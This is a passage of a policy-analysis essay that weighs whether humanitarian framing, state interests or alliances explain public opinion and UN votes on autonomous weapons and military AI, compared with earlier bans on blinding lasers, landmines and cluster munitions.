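A label alone seems to have very little effect. Kevin Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, calling them "killer robots" in some versions of the question. In a summary of their paper *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018) for the political science site Good Authority, they report that the name did not increase opposition. Asking half the sample beforehand which science-fiction films they had seen also made no difference overall. People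 who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and the film questions strengthened their reaction, but they were a small group.

Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem changed only the wording, whereas Horowitz and Rosendorf's team changed the facts by telling people that a weapon saves soldiers or kills fewer civilians. Someone who changes his mind after hearing that may be responding sensibly to new information. Young and Carpenter came closest to changing only the wording, and they found no general effect. A frame therefore probably influences the public through the claims that come with it, which opponents can check and dispute.

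Newer studies suggest that these reactions are not limited to Americans. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann repeated the test of risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about mistakes. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026), based on two American surveys, reports that moral conviction is common among the public, but that some attitudes depend on results, especially whether the weapons protect civilians.

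### What public opinion can show about governments

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

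The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on the use of force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. The human rights frame therefore seems to affect how people judge fully autonomous weapons, but not software that recommends targets.

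Jungherr and colleagues also found that only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The governments of these countries differ far more. France supports a mixture of prohibitions and regulations, Britain sees no need for a treaty, and the United States has voted against even calling for negotiations. Since the publics are so similar, public opinion can't explain much of that difference.

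Public opinion can still limit what a government dares to do. Experiments have found that poll results can change politicians' views on foreign policy, and military officers become warier of recommending force when the public opposes it. But leaders also influence public opinion. Many people probably judged President Biden's 2023 decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine by who had made it. More Democrats supported the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans were against it.

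The behaviour of diplomats needs separate evidence, and their votes at the UN provide some.

### The American change of vote

In 2024 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and the full Assembly by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. A year later the committee approved a similar text by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, but the United States voted against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI.

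The text hardly justified that fear. It asked states to pursue efforts on the opportunities and risks of military AI, and the secretary-general to organise a three-day exchange of views and report the results. The United States had the same main rivals and much the same weapons as in 2024, but the president had changed, and with him the frame, from responsible use to dominance in a race. This is close to the first of the three situations, and the result favours the view that frames matter.

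The United States changed its votes on autonomous weapons at the same time. Two of the committee counts come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
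| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completing the Geneva elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | Advancing to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The small changes in the number of votes in favour mean little, because delegates are sometimes out of the room. In 2023 the count fell from 164 in the committee to 152 in the full Assembly. In 2024 it rose from 161 to 166 because five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, added their votes, as Podar (2024) notes in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

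One reason not to make too much of the American change is that the resolutions on autonomous weapons became more demanding each year. A government could have supported the first and opposed the third without changing its mind. That explanation works less well for the resolution on military AI, which remained mild.

Second, the Trump administration has also opposed UN texts that have nothing to do with AI. In October 2026 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which passed by 178 to 1. States had adopted that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The frame behind the US votes on AI may therefore be a general distrust of the UN, which the administration applies to the AI race among other issues.

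The third reason is that the change affected measures that required little of the United States. Neither Biden nor Trump supported a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and both kept Directive 3000.09 in force. Biden's diplomats could vote for reports and consultations, and Trump's could refuse them, without changing which weapons the United States could have. The American votes support the claim that a frame can determine which voluntary and symbolic measures a government accepts, but they don't show that it can make a government accept measures that require major concessions.

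A vote in November 2025 shows how little the content of a text may matter. The committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The resolution called on nuclear powers to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of their weapons, which the United States had already promised to do. Klare reports that the American delegation still voted against it.

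### Weapons programmes beside positions

If interests decide states' positions, states that build autonomous weapons should oppose binding rules, and states without them should have no reason to. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign against these weapons, keeps a public database of state positions. By September 2026 it had recorded 130 states that had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument, roughly two-thirds of the UN's members. Most of them have no known autonomous weapons programme and so give up little by supporting binding rules, which is consistent with the sceptic's view that interests decide.

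The database is useful, but "support" covers several levels of commitment. In general, 130 states had backed a treaty, but only 76 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, and some of those 76 had never explicitly supported a binding instrument. Voting for a General Assembly resolution requires even less commitment, which helps explain why Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported a much larger number in October.

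Official statements and votes allow a closer comparison for some states.

| State | Weapons | Position on binding rules | Does it fit the sceptic's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel | Build or are developing autonomous weapons | Call a protocol premature | Yes |
| Turkey | Builds the Kargu attack drone | Opposes a step towards a binding instrument | Yes |
| China | Prototypes | Would ban weapons that meet all five of its criteria | Yes, because the ban would cost it almost nothing |
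| Switzerland | Builds air-defence guns that can fire automatically | Prefers a treaty | Not obviously |
| Pakistan | Builds armed drones, with unclear autonomy | Has wanted a treaty since 2013 | Possibly |
| Britain | Says it has no fully autonomous weapons and plans none | Sees no need for a treaty | Not obviously |

(In 2021 a UN panel wrote that the Kargu had been programmed to attack in Libya without a link to its operator.)

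Switzerland is the clearest case of a state that builds such weapons and still wants binding rules. But the two-tier treaty under discussion would restrict air-defence guns without banning them, and Swiss crews already supervise theirs, so Switzerland would give up very little. A country's support for a treaty banning its own best weapon would be much stronger evidence, but no government has clearly supported such a treaty.

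Pakistan's diplomats make humanitarian arguments for a ban, but Pakistan also has a strategic reason to want one. India is richer and has more advanced weapons, so a ban would constrain it more than Pakistan. In May 2025, Pakistan reported shooting down Israeli-made Harops, which are related to the Harpy, that India had sent across the border. The humanitarian argument may be sincere, but Pakistan's support for a ban doesn't show that it is, because Pakistan would have reason to support one anyway.

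Britain is an exception to the simple prediction in the other direction, because it opposes a ban on weapons it says it neither has nor wants. The most likely explanations are that it wants to keep the option of acquiring them or to stay close to the United States.

Some votes reflect a state's alliances more than its weapons programmes or the way the issue is framed. In 2023 Mali and Niger voted with Russia, Belarus and India against the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Neither Mali nor Niger is known to build such weapons, but both had new military governments that were forming closer ties with Russia. Burundi, which is also unlikely to be developing them, voted with the United States and Russia against the 2025 resolution on military AI. Israel abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2023, when the United States voted in favour, and opposed the 2026 resolution, as did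 the United States.

Producing many weapons doesn't determine a government's position either. France, one of the world's largest arms exporters, accepts that states should prohibit some autonomous weapons. Interests explain the broad pattern well, since the firmest opponents are among the leading developers, but they are less useful for predicting what the states in between will do.

### Did humanitarian campaigns produce earlier bans?

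Campaigners cite three treaties as proof that a humanitarian frame can overcome military interests. In each case the frame came before the treaty, but that doesn't establish that it caused the treaty. The campaigners' claim depends on whether states gave up something they wanted.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the closest parallel to a ban on autonomous weapons, because states agreed on it before armies had used the lasers widely. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch had argued that deliberately blinding soldiers was cruel. The United States, which was developing laser weapons, dropped its opposition to a ban that year. But the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use laser range-finders and lasers that disable sensors. Commanders lost no essential ability, because their troops could still shoot enemy soldiers. Autonomous weapons are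 expected to offer speed, range and resistance to jamming, which commanders would find harder to replace.

Armies did use landmines, and campaigners for a ban disputed the military's view that it needed them. In a 1996 study of mines in 26 conflicts, the ICRC concluded that their military value was limited. A government that believed this could join the 1997 ban without thinking it had given up much. Frame and interest are hard to separate in this case, because the ICRC changed what some governments thought their interests were. No comparable study has found that autonomous drones are of little use to armies, and many armies have concluded the opposite from the war in Ukraine.

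Cluster munitions provide the best evidence that a frame can change the outcome. These weapons scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode on landing and kill civilians later. Britain had used them in Iraq in 2003 and wanted to keep two types, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to give up both during the final negotiations in May 2008. Evidence from the 2006 war in Lebanon had helped by showing that bombs expected to fail about 1 percent of the time failed far more often. Campaigners had used these failure rates, the kind of evidence that belongs to the technology frame, to support a humanitarian demand.

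Even so, states kept some of the weapons they valued. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy enough, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Germany had such a weapon, an artillery shell that releases two submunitions, each using its own sensors to search for a vehicle. Governments exempted it partly because it could find its own target, the ability that the present campaign wants to restrict.

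Landmines and cluster munitions had also left thousands of identifiable victims, whom campaigners could bring to conferences. Few deaths have been firmly linked to autonomous weapons so far.

Looking only at these three treaties makes humanitarian campaigns seem more successful than they are. Campaigners have also sought a ban on ammunition made of depleted uranium, a dense metal left over from making nuclear fuel. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on this ammunition by large majorities since 2007, over American, British and French opposition, but states have not negotiated a treaty. So far the campaign against autonomous weapons looks more like this one than like the landmine campaign.

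States can also leave a ban after joining it. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack, although unexploded bombs were as dangerous to civilians as when it joined.
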